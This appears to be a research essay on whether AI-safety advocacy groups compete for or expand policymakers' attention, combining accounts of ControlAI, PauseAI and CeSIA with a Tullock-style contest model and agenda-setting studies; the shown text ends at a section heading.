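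Giving every group a veto would replace the mistake with the opposite one. If the advertisement were worth 1 to the cause and all five groups had to approve it, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of them would block it. Joint letters carry this risk when every signatory has to accept every line.

One objection to conformity is that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that an imagined vote could include outsiders who would have wanted the leak. They concede that conformity does harm where people are already too reluctant to act alone. Parts of AI policy may have this problem, as when the civil-society groups named no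 specific risk in their joint submission.

People can also abuse the argument. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. But Bostrom and colleagues ask everyone to adjust, so a cautious group would have to accept a vote that went against it.

### Restraint or separation

People who agree that the groups share a reputation can still disagree about what to do. One option is restraint, in which bold groups hold back, either by choice or because cautious groups and donors make them. Another is separation, in which bold groups go ahead while the others make clear that they are different.

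In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht wanted some organisations to be free to make outrageous claims, as long as others could keep their distance. Later in 2025, as PauseAI's protests grew and advocates promoted a new book on extinction from AI, he took a more restrictive line in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, urging donors to dissociate themselves from attempts to build a mass movement and credible organisations to stay out of them.

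Leicht argued that people who know little about AI safety will judge all of it by whatever gets the most coverage. He also cited research on environmental protest to argue that moderates can benefit from radicals if people see the two as clearly distinct. He doubted that people would see them that way in AI safety, because the same donors would probably support both.

His other reason is that advocacy groups can damage the public's own credibility. Leicht thinks 99 senators voted in 2025 to drop the moratorium on state AI laws because they believed the opposition to it was genuine. A politician who hears from 5,000 worried voters cares less about those 5,000 votes than about the many other voters who may feel the same. If she learns that an advocacy group recruited and coached the callers, she can infer much less from them about everyone else. She may then dismiss even the people who would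 have called without being recruited.

The two positions are consistent if separation works only when outsiders can tell the groups apart. Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists worried about copyright, to a mass movement. He names Encode, which has combined its identity as a youth organisation with work on laws against sexual abuse images of children. If a group like that made a mistake, few people would blame a think tank that studies loss of control.

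Restraint only works if somebody enforces it. A major donor can refuse to fund protests, but can't stop a group that finds money elsewhere. When donors hold a group back, they also confirm the suspicion that a few rich people direct the whole field. Separation doesn't need anyone's permission, but groups have to criticise people they may agree with on most things.

### Opponents who lump the groups together anyway

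Being distinct from other groups may not help an organisation if opponents refuse to acknowledge the difference. In September 2026, senior voices in the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with one's money and career, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). They accused the movement, from which many AI safety groups grew, of promoting AI "doom". In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern. The following month, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review, described political action committees, philanthropies, research non-profits and advocacy groups as one "sprawling network".

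Leicht had expected something like this. Some advocates avoid public arguments because they don't want to give opponents ammunition, but Leicht answers that it "will be manufactured anyways". Silence therefore offers little protection, while open disagreement gives people a reason to doubt the story of a single network. He also thinks that how well bad-faith attacks work depends partly on what the groups do. By 2026 he was pointing to officials such as Emil Michael and Sean Cairncross, who take a hard line on AI and national security, and he doubted that opponents could convincingly portray such people as part of the AI safety movement.

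This reply is strongest for undecided listeners. An aide who has watched two advocacy groups quarrel over a bill for a year might be swayed, because she now knows something about each of them and can, in Tirole's terms, rely more on a group's own record and less on other groups' records. The same quarrel will not sway a White House adviser who wants to discredit AI regulation.

But some of the connections opponents allege are real. Some groups share donors and former colleagues, and a public argument won't hide that from anyone who looks at their grants. Leicht acknowledges that groups can't simply choose different donors. He hopes that a conservative or labour group could raise money from people who would never give to "AI safety", which would make the separation real. Until that happens, a group that wants to be judged on its own record will have to explain who funds it.

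## The view that more voices increase the attention available to all

The first two views assume that lawmakers already hear plenty about AI risk. People who hold the third view think most lawmakers have heard almost nothing about it, so a new group will usually reach someone nobody else has spoken to. They also think that if another group has already warned a lawmaker, the new group's warning is more believable.

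### Policymakers who have never had the conversation

The head of CeSIA estimates in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. The estimate covers ministers and the advisers, officials and journalists around them, because a law depends on the people who draft, enforce and explain it. The CeSIA head says that at the start of a typical meeting, a senior policymaker doesn't yet know that serious people are worried.

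This is an impression from two years of meetings, mostly in Europe and at international bodies, and Washington may be different. Senior people often told the head of CeSIA that an institution was "already covered", when sometimes one person had given one talk there in 2023. As far as its head knows, CeSIA was the first organisation to brief three major international institutions on loss of control. If these cases are typical, donors are making a mistake when they refuse to fund a second group because it looks redundant.

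Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, explains officials' lack of interest differently. He thinks many have heard about artificial general intelligence and dismissed it because people in global policy circles see it as an American imperialist idea. The head of CeSIA replies that Ball himself changed some minds at a summit in Delhi, and that officials who distrust the messenger need to hear from advocates with no ties to American companies. That is a fair answer, but if Ball is right, more voices will help only when they differ from the ones officials have already dismissed.

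### Why repetition might persuade

The CeSIA head's case for repetition starts with deep canvassing, in which campaigners have long, personal conversations with voters on their doorsteps. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that ten minutes of this shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The CeSIA head reasons that if one of the best known methods of persuasion does so little, half an hour with a minister's chief of staff, who has twenty other priorities, should do almost nothing. The message therefore has to be repeated, preferably by someone else. The CeSIA head admits to often ignoring a problem until a second, independent source raises it.

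But Broockman and Kalla's result shows only that one conversation has a weak effect. Several together might also have a weak effect. Even if the effects added up and never faded, it would take about twelve conversations to move someone by one standard deviation. The post also cites a long debate in advertising over whether people need two, three or four exposures to a message. That debate has little bearing on whether independent voices persuade people, because advertisers repeat their own message.

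An example with invented numbers shows why they might. Suppose an aide thinks there is a 10% chance that loss of control is a serious problem, and will start working on it once she thinks it more likely than not. She believes that any group is twice as likely to warn her if the problem is real as if it isn't. Each independent warning then doubles the odds:

| Warnings she has heard | Her estimate if the groups are independent | Her estimate if the later groups repeat the first |
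|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 31% | 18% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 64% | 18% |
| 5 | 78% | 18% |

She does nothing after the first three groups visit, but the fourth would have failed without them, and all four benefit once she starts work. The fifth makes her more confident but doesn't change what she does. An extra voice is therefore most valuable when its audience has heard some warnings but not enough to act.

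This would also make it hard for any group to know whether its own meetings work. The post quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who thinks credit for recent policy successes is hard to assign, partly because several groups' independent testimony together formed a credible body of expert opinion.

### How easily advocates get meetings

Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group that has since closed. He wrote in 2025 that congressional staff seldom turned him away. The most senior staff were hard to schedule, but they were almost always happy to talk once they met him. He thought this was partly because warnings about AI and public safety were still new to them.

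Novelty wears off, though, and the fiftieth group to bring the same warning may be less welcome. Green-Lowe also estimated how little time staff have for each proposal. A staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas has 500 hours for technology. If technology includes twenty topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if there are 25 proposals about AI, each gets one hour. Allowing for interruptions, he thought 20 or 30 minutes was more realistic.

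His two observations are compatible if the 25 hours can grow. If new groups persuaded the staffer to spend 50 hours on AI, each of the 25 proposals could get two hours. But if those groups also brought 25 new proposals, each would get only one hour again, so new voices help the existing groups most when they don't bring new requests.

ControlAI has tested access on a larger scale with a British campaign that began in December 2024, when it had no parliamentary contacts and about three staff working on Parliament. According to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by May 2026 the organisation had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians had signed a statement recognising extinction risk and calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

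Samuel Buteau, who posts online as Ishual, has worked almost alone in Canada. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), he reports that since July 2025 he has given more than 200 briefings to over 135 lawmakers, nearly a third of the Canadian Parliament. More than 40 parliamentarians publicly support the campaign's Canadian statement. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that more than 400 lawmakers have been briefed across Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, up from the 279 recorded in March in *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* (Andrea, 2026).

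One person briefed a third of a parliament, which would have been impossible if lawmakers had no time left for AI risk. But the British results do not fit well with the idea that a single meeting achieves almost nothing. Of the politicians who did not already support ControlAI's campaign when they met its staff, 48.5% went on to sign. Perhaps those who agreed to a meeting were already sympathetic, or had heard similar warnings elsewhere. A signature may also be much easier to get than a change of mind.

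Access to ministers is also much scarcer. In the British government's disclosures for late 2024 to late 2025, lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers, who hold no government post, so this is not a fair measure of its success. But it remains unclear whether ministers, who matter more, have any time to spare.

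### Doing part of a legislator's work

New groups can also help a legislator get more done in the same time by doing some of her work, as in Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy. Their argument uses a budget line, which shows the combinations of two things that someone can get from a fixed amount of money or time. Suppose a senator's office has 40 hours a month for an AI audit bill and a farm bill, and each step forward on either takes ten hours. The senator can take four steps in total, divided between the bills however she likes, and she takes two on each.

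An advocacy group then offers to do half the work on the AI bill by drafting text and finding witnesses. Each step on that bill now takes her office five hours. If she spent the whole month on AI, she could take eight steps instead of four, while a month spent on farming would still give her four, so her budget line pivots outwards only at the AI end. If she still divides her time equally, she takes four steps on AI instead of two and still takes two on farming, so the farm lobby loses nothing.

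A senator who instead wanted the bills to advance together would move some hours to the farm bill and take about 2.7 steps on each, so the AI group would have helped the farm lobby too. One who wanted the quickest success might spend all her time on the AI bill and let the farm bill stall. The same reasoning applies if the second bill is also about AI and belongs to another advocacy group. Help for one group's bill can speed up the other's, have no effect on it or stop it, depending on what the legislator wants.

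The help is useless to a senator who doesn't care about AI, because she won't take even a step that requires little effort. Repetition might make policymakers care, and the help is useful only once they do.

ControlAI has given this kind of help to Alex Sobel, a Labour MP. In March 2026 Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. This saved Sobel work but couldn't get him more debating time in Parliament. His was a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government, and such bills rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them.

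### Voters that politicians can point to

A politician who is persuaded and has a finished bill may still decide that acting is too risky. PauseAI's answer is to organise voters who will support her. Da Rui and Fournes make PauseAI's case in a 2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who believes everything in an excellent ControlAI briefing but does nothing because no constituents write to her about it. They also describe a real member, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with them at a conference in February but asked for more public support.

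Fournes, who runs PauseAI, compares politicians to fund managers, who usually keep their clients if they lose money when everyone else does, but not if they lose it alone. Politicians who warn about AI before their colleagues take a similar risk, and each visible supporter makes it safer for the next politician to speak. More voices could therefore help even if they persuaded nobody, because some politicians are already persuaded and are waiting for others to speak out too.

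The British evidence on whether public pressure works is mixed. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with only five to ten signatures, or at best one per thousand emails. Some of the emails may also have made it easier to get meetings. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature law that relies on pressure from constituents, did much better. It recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year with one or two staff working on Parliament, or 22 to 45 per staff member, compared with about 31 for each of ControlAI's three staff. Zero Hour had the advantage of a familiar subject, but these figures don't support lgonza's conclusion that direct briefings recruit more politicians per staff member.

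PauseAI sees itself as complementing groups that brief politicians and write policy. But da Rui and Fournes list "crowding out" among the ways PauseAI could fail, meaning that it might absorb money or attention that would do more good elsewhere. They concede this would be hard to observe.

### When another voice helps

Groups are most likely to help each other when they reach new audiences or make compatible requests. The head of CeSIA complains that advocates often do neither, arriving at summits as "scattered voices" with different demands. The complaint is fair, because an official who agrees with five groups but receives five incompatible requests may well do nothing.

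*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* holds up the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons as a model. The campaign persuaded hundreds of organisations to ask for a ban, got the idea onto the international agenda and won a Nobel Prize. AI groups could unite behind agreed red lines, or an international agency like the one for nuclear energy. The head of CeSIA thinks which demand the groups choose may matter less than whether they agree on one. One advocate who has tried to coordinate American groups found the effort only somewhat useful, because the groups have different funders, principles and interests.

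Coordination can also make the groups less persuasive. If the aide learns that four groups agreed on their message in a joint call, she should count them as closer to one voice than four, which in the example above would leave her near 18%. The same is true if they all rely on one report or one donor's advice. A shared request is most convincing when groups reach it for their own reasons. For example, a union worried about jobs and a security think tank worried about hackers might both come to want audits. The CeSIA head's advice is therefore harder to follow than it sounds, because groups have to agree on what to ask for without seeming to have planned it.

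### Curiosity or influence

Lawmakers may accept meetings out of curiosity about AI, so Sobel's bill is a better test of whether those meetings have any effect. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Backing a ban is a much bigger commitment for a politician than making a general statement in favour of regulation, so these lawmakers had gone well beyond curiosity. But the government refused, calling the bill the wrong approach.

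*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring measures narrower than a ban to address risks to national security. If those become law, ControlAI could reasonably claim some credit, but ministers had other reasons to worry about security that year. Even for the signatures, lgonza concedes that nobody knows how many politicians would have reached similar views without a briefing.

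Events may do more than advocates to increase attention. The head of CeSIA grants that Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised fears of cyberattacks, may have raised political awareness of that danger more than every civil-society group combined. The head argues that advocates are still needed because people have to understand a danger before they can recognise a warning of it. After Mythos, ministers' advisers took cyberattacks more seriously, but most didn't go on to worry about loss of control. The argument is plausible, though their reaction could also mean that years of advocacy had prepared them poorly.

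Almost everyone who reports that there is room for more voices benefits if donors believe it. Green-Lowe was raising money for his group when he made his case for more lobbying. PauseAI warned in its appeal that its funds would run out in October 2026. lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and includes some of its staff, and the head of CeSIA tells readers to discount the argument for the same reason. Their records of meetings are still useful, but they come only from the advocates. Some of the offices that met ControlAI may have turned away a child-safety group that week. British MPs don't have to publish the diaries that would settle this.

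## A model of when one group's gain is another's loss

The three views differ partly over quantities. If advocacy groups tried twice as hard, a congressional office might spend no more time on AI, a little more, or more than twice as much. A child-safety group's extra hour with an aide might be worth nothing to a group that worries about loss of control, or almost as much as an hour of its own. A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows which of these quantities determine whether one group's gain is another's loss.

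### Sharing a total that can grow

Suppose several groups put effort into reaching the same office. Group *j* makes an effort of *x*ⱼ and all the groups together make a total effort of *X*. The office spends *V*(*X*) hours a month on AI, which may depend on how hard the groups try. Each group's share of those hours equals its share of the effort, so group *j* receives

*A*ⱼ = *V*(*X*) × *x*ⱼ / *X*

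The sharing rule comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who in 1980 described a contest in which people spend money to win a prize and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that the same fraction can instead represent a share of the prize. This version suits attention because an office can divide its attention among groups. *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (2018) uses it to model lobbyists competing for public funds.

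If another group tries harder while group *j* carries on as before, the total may grow, but group *j*'s share of it shrinks. Group *j*'s attention is its own effort multiplied by *V*/*X*, the number of hours the office gives for each unit of effort. Its own effort hasn't changed, so it gains only if *V*/*X* rises, which requires total attention to grow by a larger percentage than total effort. In calculus, the effect of a little more effort by another group *i* is

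∂*A*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ = (*x*ⱼ*V*/*X*²) × (ε − 1)

Here ε is the elasticity of attention, the percentage by which total attention rises when total effort rises by one per cent. Group *j* gains if ε is above 1 and loses if it is below 1.

Suppose a child-safety group and a loss-of-control group each put in 10 units of effort and split 40 hours of attention equally. The child-safety group then doubles its effort. Total effort rises by half, from 20 to 30 units. If total attention has a constant elasticity ε with respect to total effort, it becomes 40 × 1.5^ε hours.

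| Elasticity of attention | Total hours | Child-safety group | Loss-of-control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 40 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 49.0 | 32.7 | 16.3 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 73.5 | 49.0 | 24.5 |

Attention is zero-sum only when the elasticity is 0. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) describes a similar situation among makers of digital products, who can keep increasing their output while their customers' attention stays about the same.

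At an elasticity of 0.5, the office spends nine more hours on AI, yet the loss-of-control group loses almost four hours. Evidence that total attention has grown would therefore refute the claim that attention is zero-sum, but it wouldn't resolve the loss-of-control group's complaint. For this reason, much of the argument over crowding out could continue even if everybody had the same data.

One type of prize in Corchón's survey helps to explain this loss. It has a fixed part and a part that grows in proportion to effort. Suppose the office always spends 20 hours on AI, plus one hour for each unit of effort. The total again starts at 40 hours, and rises to 50 when the child-safety group doubles its effort. The loss-of-control group keeps the ten hours from its own effort, but its share of the fixed 20 hours falls from ten to 6.7. Groups will compete for the fixed part as long as an office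 would spend some time on AI anyway and its extra time grows only in proportion to effort.

The published model closest to this one is in Chung (1996), *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*. Chung assumes that each extra unit of effort adds less to the prize than the one before. This keeps the elasticity below 1, so one contestant's extra effort always reduces what the others win.

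Chung proved that under Tullock's rule the contestants always make more effort than is best for them as a group, where the best effort is the one that maximises the surplus (the prize minus total effort). At that level, a little more effort hardly changes the surplus, but it wins the contestant who makes it a larger share of the prize. In Chung's example the prize is 2√*X*, which has an elasticity of 0.5. The best total effort is 1, which leaves a surplus of 1. Two contestants make 2.25 units of effort between them and keep a surplus of 0.75. Ten contestants make 3.61 units and keep only 0.19. A donor who pays for ten competing campaigns could therefore waste most of the benefit even though the campaigns increase total attention.

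### When groups want some of the same things

Chung's contestants care only about what they win themselves. Advocacy groups often care about what the others win too. Goal overlap, *a*, is how much one group values attention won by another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as its own). If group *j* has a share *s* of the total, its position is worth

*A*ⱼ + *a*(*V* − *A*ⱼ) = *V* × [*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*]

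When other groups raise total effort by one per cent, *V* grows by ε per cent and *s* falls by one per cent. The growth in *V* adds ε*V*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*] to the value of group *j*'s position, in hundredths, and the fall in *s* takes away *V*(1 − *a*)*s*. Group *j* therefore gains if

ε > (1 − *a*)*s* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*]

If the loss-of-control group has half the attention and values the child-safety group's hours half as much as its own, this threshold is one third. At an elasticity of 0.5, the value of its position rises from 20 + 10 = 30 hours to 16.3 + 16.3 = 32.7 hours when the child-safety group doubles its effort. The loss-of-control group is better off even though its own attention falls from 20 hours to 16.3.

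The threshold depends on a group's size as well as its goals:

| Goal overlap | Group with 10% of the attention | Group with 50% | Group with 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.2 | No elasticity is high enough | 1.5 | 1.26 |

A small group gains easily from its allies' efforts because it has few hours of attention to lose. In a field of dozens of groups with similar goals, most are in this position, so even a very low elasticity would leave them better off when another group expands. A group that already gets most of the attention has more reason to object to a newcomer, even one it largely agrees with.

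The bottom row of the table extends the scale to groups that oppose each other. A negative overlap means that group *j* would rather the other group's hours went to nobody. The threshold then rises above 1, so group *j* can lose even if it gets more attention. If two equal groups want opposite things (an overlap of −1), each hour one wins cancels an hour won by the other, and growth in the total helps neither group. Overlap can also differ between issues. Groups that took opposite sides on Trahan and Obernolte's draft bill might have a negative overlap on pre-emption and a high one on audits.

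Economists have studied similar preferences. Linster (1993), in *A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior*, analysed contests in which a player who doesn't win may still care who does. Tullock's original contest and a contest for a public good are special cases. López and Vives (2016), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, give each firm a weight on its rivals' profits. This weight has the same form as goal overlap and runs from 0 for independent firms to 1 for a cartel. They trace it to what the economist Francis Edgeworth called "effective sympathy" in 1881. In their model, the weight rises when firms have the same investors. Advocacy groups with the same donors might come to value each other's success for a similar reason.

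Goal overlap can also reverse Chung's conclusion about wasted effort. Suppose the two contestants in the 2√*X* example each value what the other wins. They put in too much effort if their overlap is below one third, but too little if it is above, because neither takes full account of how much its work helps the other. With an overlap of 0.5, they would put in 1.56 units of effort between them, although 2.25 would be best for the pair. A donor should therefore pay the groups to do more when overlap is above one third and restrain them when it is below.

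### Adding trust and opposition

An hour with an aide is worth less to a group if the aide doubts what the group tells her, or if opponents persuade her to ignore it the next day. One way to include this is to multiply the office's hours by two further factors, one for shared trust and one for counter-mobilisation, which is the effort or spending that a group's visible effort provokes from opponents. *V* then measures useful attention instead of hours.

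When factors multiply each other, their elasticities add. Suppose that one per cent more effort by advocacy groups raises the office's hours by 0.8%, but lowers its trust in the groups by 0.3% and provokes opposition that takes away another 0.2%. The overall elasticity is then 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.3, just under the threshold of one third, so a group with half the attention and an overlap of 0.5 would lose from a small increase in the other group's effort. If only the office's hours mattered, the elasticity would be 0.8, well above the threshold, and the group would gain.

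However, the loss is tiny. If the child-safety group raised its effort from 10 units to 13.3, the value of the loss-of-control group's position would fall from 30 hours to 29.9. If the child-safety group went on to double its effort, the value would rise to 30.1, because the threshold falls as the loss-of-control group's share shrinks. At these values, the groups should worry less about each other than about the quality of their own work. But a modest change in any of the three elasticities would change this conclusion. If extra voices raised trust by 0.1% instead of lowering it by 0.3%, the total would be 0.7, and both groups would clearly benefit.

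Larger damage to trust could make the overall elasticity negative. If it were −0.5 and the child-safety group doubled its effort, total useful attention would fall from 40 hours to 32.7. The child-safety group's attention would still rise from 20 hours to 21.8, while the loss-of-control group's would fall to 10.9. A group with half the attention gains from its own extra effort as long as the elasticity is above −1, so it may have good reason to continue a campaign that harms the field, and it would not see that harm in its own results.

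This example applies the same loss of trust to every group, so the shared trust factor would matter less if groups separated as Leicht recommends.

Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, modelled policy as the result of pressure from competing sides that respond to each other. Ando, in *Do interest groups compete?*, tested for such responses in proposed additions to the US endangered species list, but the results did not support the idea that groups react to each other's pressure. The −0.2 in the example could therefore be too pessimistic, at least for quieter policy fights.

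### What the model leaves out

The model includes effort but not quality, although a good one-page summary can win more of an aide's time than a month of telephone calls. Groups can also improve each other's work without winning more attention for anyone. In *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026), online creators compete for a fixed amount of attention, but one creator's effort can raise the quality of the others' work. A think tank's research might do the same for other groups' briefings, which would make the half-hours those groups already get more useful.

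Dividing attention in proportion to effort, as Tullock's rule does, is also an assumption. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares it with a rule in which success depends on the difference between two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. Under Tullock's rule, a group that makes 20 units of effort against another's 10 gets two-thirds of the attention, but a group that makes 110 against 100 gets only 52%. If only the difference mattered, the group making more effort would get the same share in both cases.

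Corchón sets out five conditions that together imply a sharing rule like Tullock's, but doubts the one requiring that when a contestant leaves, the others keep the same chances relative to each other. Among advocacy groups, this would mean that if a group asking for audits closed, its hours would go to all the remaining groups in proportion to their effort. Another group asking for audits would probably get more than its proportional share. The model therefore tends to understate competition between similar groups and overstate it between different ones.

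Doubling a group's effort also doesn't always double its claim on an office's time. Contest models allow for this by raising each contestant's effort to a power, *r*. If *r* is below 1, extra effort wins a group less of the others' share. For groups of equal size with no goal overlap, the elasticity of attention above which one group's effort helps another falls from 1 to *r*, so at *r* = 0.5 an elasticity of 0.6 would be enough. Chung found a similar reversal in the 2√*X* example, where contestants make too little effort once *r* is below 0.5. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) follows the usual practice of calling *r* the "elasticity", but *r* is not the elasticity of attention.

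The calculations also assume that the other groups don't respond, but they may. *Competition and Nonprofit's Strategic Responses* (Gayle and Harrison, 2026), which also multiplies each charity's share by a market total, found that American charities mostly cut their fundraising when rivals raised theirs. The response may depend on whether the total can grow. In the model in *Goodwill bazaar* (Aldashev and Verdier, 2010), having more charities leads each to fundraise more if total donations are fixed, but less if donations can grow and the charities cooperate to attract new donors.

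An office can spend 60 hours on AI and still support only one bill, so more attention does not always bring more influence. When groups compete for a single place on the agenda, Cotton and Dellis's model fits better than this one.

A constant elasticity also leaves out timing and thresholds, such as the number of warnings an aide needs to hear before she acts. Suppose total attention is 80*X*²/(*X*² + 400) hours, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off below 80. A group that always makes five units of effort would fare as follows:

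| Total effort by all groups | Total hours | Elasticity | Hours for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 20 | 40 | 1 | 10 |
| 40 | 64 | 0.4 | 8 |

Newcomers help the group until total effort reaches 20 and harm it afterwards. Somebody who had worked with officials new to the subject could therefore be right that more advocates helped everyone there, and somebody who had worked in a capital crowded with advocates could be right that the opposite was true. Aldashev, Marini and Verdier (2014), in *Brothers in alms?*, make a similar point about fundraising. They imagine a donor who dislikes Greenpeace's methods and gives it nothing, but comes to care more about the environment and later gives to the World Wildlife Fund. They expect this benefit to be largest when an issue is new to donors.

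### The facts in dispute

Each group can judge its own goal overlap with the others. The remaining quantities depend on how lawmakers, the public, donors and opponents behave, which leaves four questions of fact:

1. When advocacy groups try harder, how much does total attention to AI grow, and does attention to one AI risk come at the expense of another?
2. When several groups lobby for the same thing, do their separate voices add up, or does each one add less than the last?
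3. Does one group's conduct make outsiders trust the other groups more or less, and how well can outsiders tell them apart?
4. Do donors give more in total when more groups ask, and how much of what advocates spend do opponents cancel by spending more themselves?

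## Evidence on attention: whether it is fixed, and whether one AI risk crowds out another

Communication researchers were studying competition for attention long before AI lobbying began. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that attention to public issues is zero-sum because people raise far more problems than a democracy can deal with at once. A new issue can therefore join the public agenda only at the expense of others.

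In Zhu's account, the limit tightens as issues move from interest groups towards policy. Interest groups can raise many issues, although Zhu thought they too had reached a limit, because new groups had to compete with established ones for the same supporters. The news media had less room. An American network newscast at the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the New York Times usually carried seven or eight. Cable news and newsletters were adding space, but Zhu saw little evidence that they were adding issues. He thought the most basic limit was the audience. Even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average.

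### Zhu's test

Zhu's model treats public concern as people moving between issues. News about an issue wins over some of the people who were more worried about something else, while news about other issues draws some of its own audience away. With one competing issue, the weekly change in the share of people who consider an issue the most important is

Δ*P* = *b* × *M* × *Q* − *c* × *N* × *P*

Here *M* is the previous week's coverage of the issue and *N* is the coverage of its competitor. *P* is the share of people who were worried about the issue and *Q* is the share who were worried about the competitor. *b* and *c* measure how strongly coverage moves people.

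Suppose *b* and *c* are both 0.01, 10% of people name the budget deficit as the top problem, and 30% name a war. If the news carries ten stories about the deficit and five about the war, the deficit gains 0.01 × 10 × 30 = 3 percentage points and loses 0.01 × 5 × 10 = 0.5. When few people name an issue, as is roughly the case with AI today, many more people could start naming it than could stop.

Zhu tested the model on the deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession in the United States between June 1990 and April 1991. He counted stories on the front page of the New York Times and on three networks' evening news, then compared the counts with 16 national polls in which people named the country's most important problem.

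The deficit and the war competed as Zhu expected, with about equal strength in both directions. War news drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and deficit news drew it back around the government shutdown in October. But news about either subject increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributed this to reporters often speculating about damage to the economy when they covered the deficit or the war.

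Zhu concluded that competition was the norm because four of the six effects he measured went the way he predicted. But two of those four were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, which leaves two clear cases of competition and two clear cases of the opposite. He also acknowledged that the three issues made up only about 40% of poll answers, and that he had assumed people switched only among those three.

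The poll question also forces a trade-off between issues, because someone who must name a single most important problem can't name both the war and the deficit. One issue's gain has to be another's loss, even if everyone starts spending twice as long on politics. When people are free to name more issues, they name four or five. This suggests a real limit on the number of issues, but it is weak evidence of how much time people give to them.

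Zhu's recession result may be the most useful one for AI groups. Concern about one problem rose with coverage of another because reporters connected the two, and reporters can easily connect a cyberattack by an AI system with the fear of losing control of AI.

### Later tests

Zhu studied competition between very different issues, such as a war and a budget, while Jang and Park (2017), in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, looked for competition within a single story. The South Korean ferry Sewol capsized in April 2014, killing more than 300 people, most of them school students. Many Koreans blamed the government for the failed rescue. Others blamed the ferry's owner, Yu Byung-eun, and critics suspected the government of encouraging people to blame him in order to protect itself.

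Jang and Park tracked both targets for 122 days. On days when online news coverage of Yu was one standard deviation higher, coverage of the government was 0.29 standard deviations lower, after allowing for trends and days of the week. The drop was between 0.28 and 0.42 in each of four newspapers, two conservative and two liberal, so a newspaper's politics made little difference. The drop was 0.36 on Twitter and 0.25 on blogs. Twitter has no fixed amount of space for posts, which suggests that the limit was people's attention.

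But tweets about Yu largely followed news reports about him, so Twitter is not a fully independent test. Coverage of Yu also jumped with the news of his death, which may account for some of the pattern. And the figures don't show whether the government lost as many articles as Yu gained, as it would if attention were strictly zero-sum.

The study is still the closest parallel to rivalry among AI advocacy groups. After an AI system breaks into another company's computers, one group may blame the developer's poor security while another blames the lack of a federal law. Reporters covering the incident have to choose which explanation to lead with.

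Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, studied the public agenda as a whole, using Gallup's polls on the most important problem from 1958 to 2020. They tested whether issues competed, helped each other or had no effect on each other. Competition prevailed, according to *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a summary from the research centre that Zhu directs. The balance between competition and cooperation also stayed about the same for six decades, even as television, cable and the internet transformed the news.

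A stable balance doesn't prove that the agenda's capacity stayed the same, because issues could compete just as hard for a larger amount of attention. But none of these studies found that the capacity grew, and the Korean results suggest that unlimited space online did not remove the limit. The best guess is that the public can keep only a few issues in mind at once, much as in 1958, though the issues keep changing.

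This supports the view that attention is zero-sum between AI and other issues, such as inflation or immigration. It doesn't settle whether AI groups compete with each other, because all of them could gain if AI took up more of the agenda.

### How much attention AI gets

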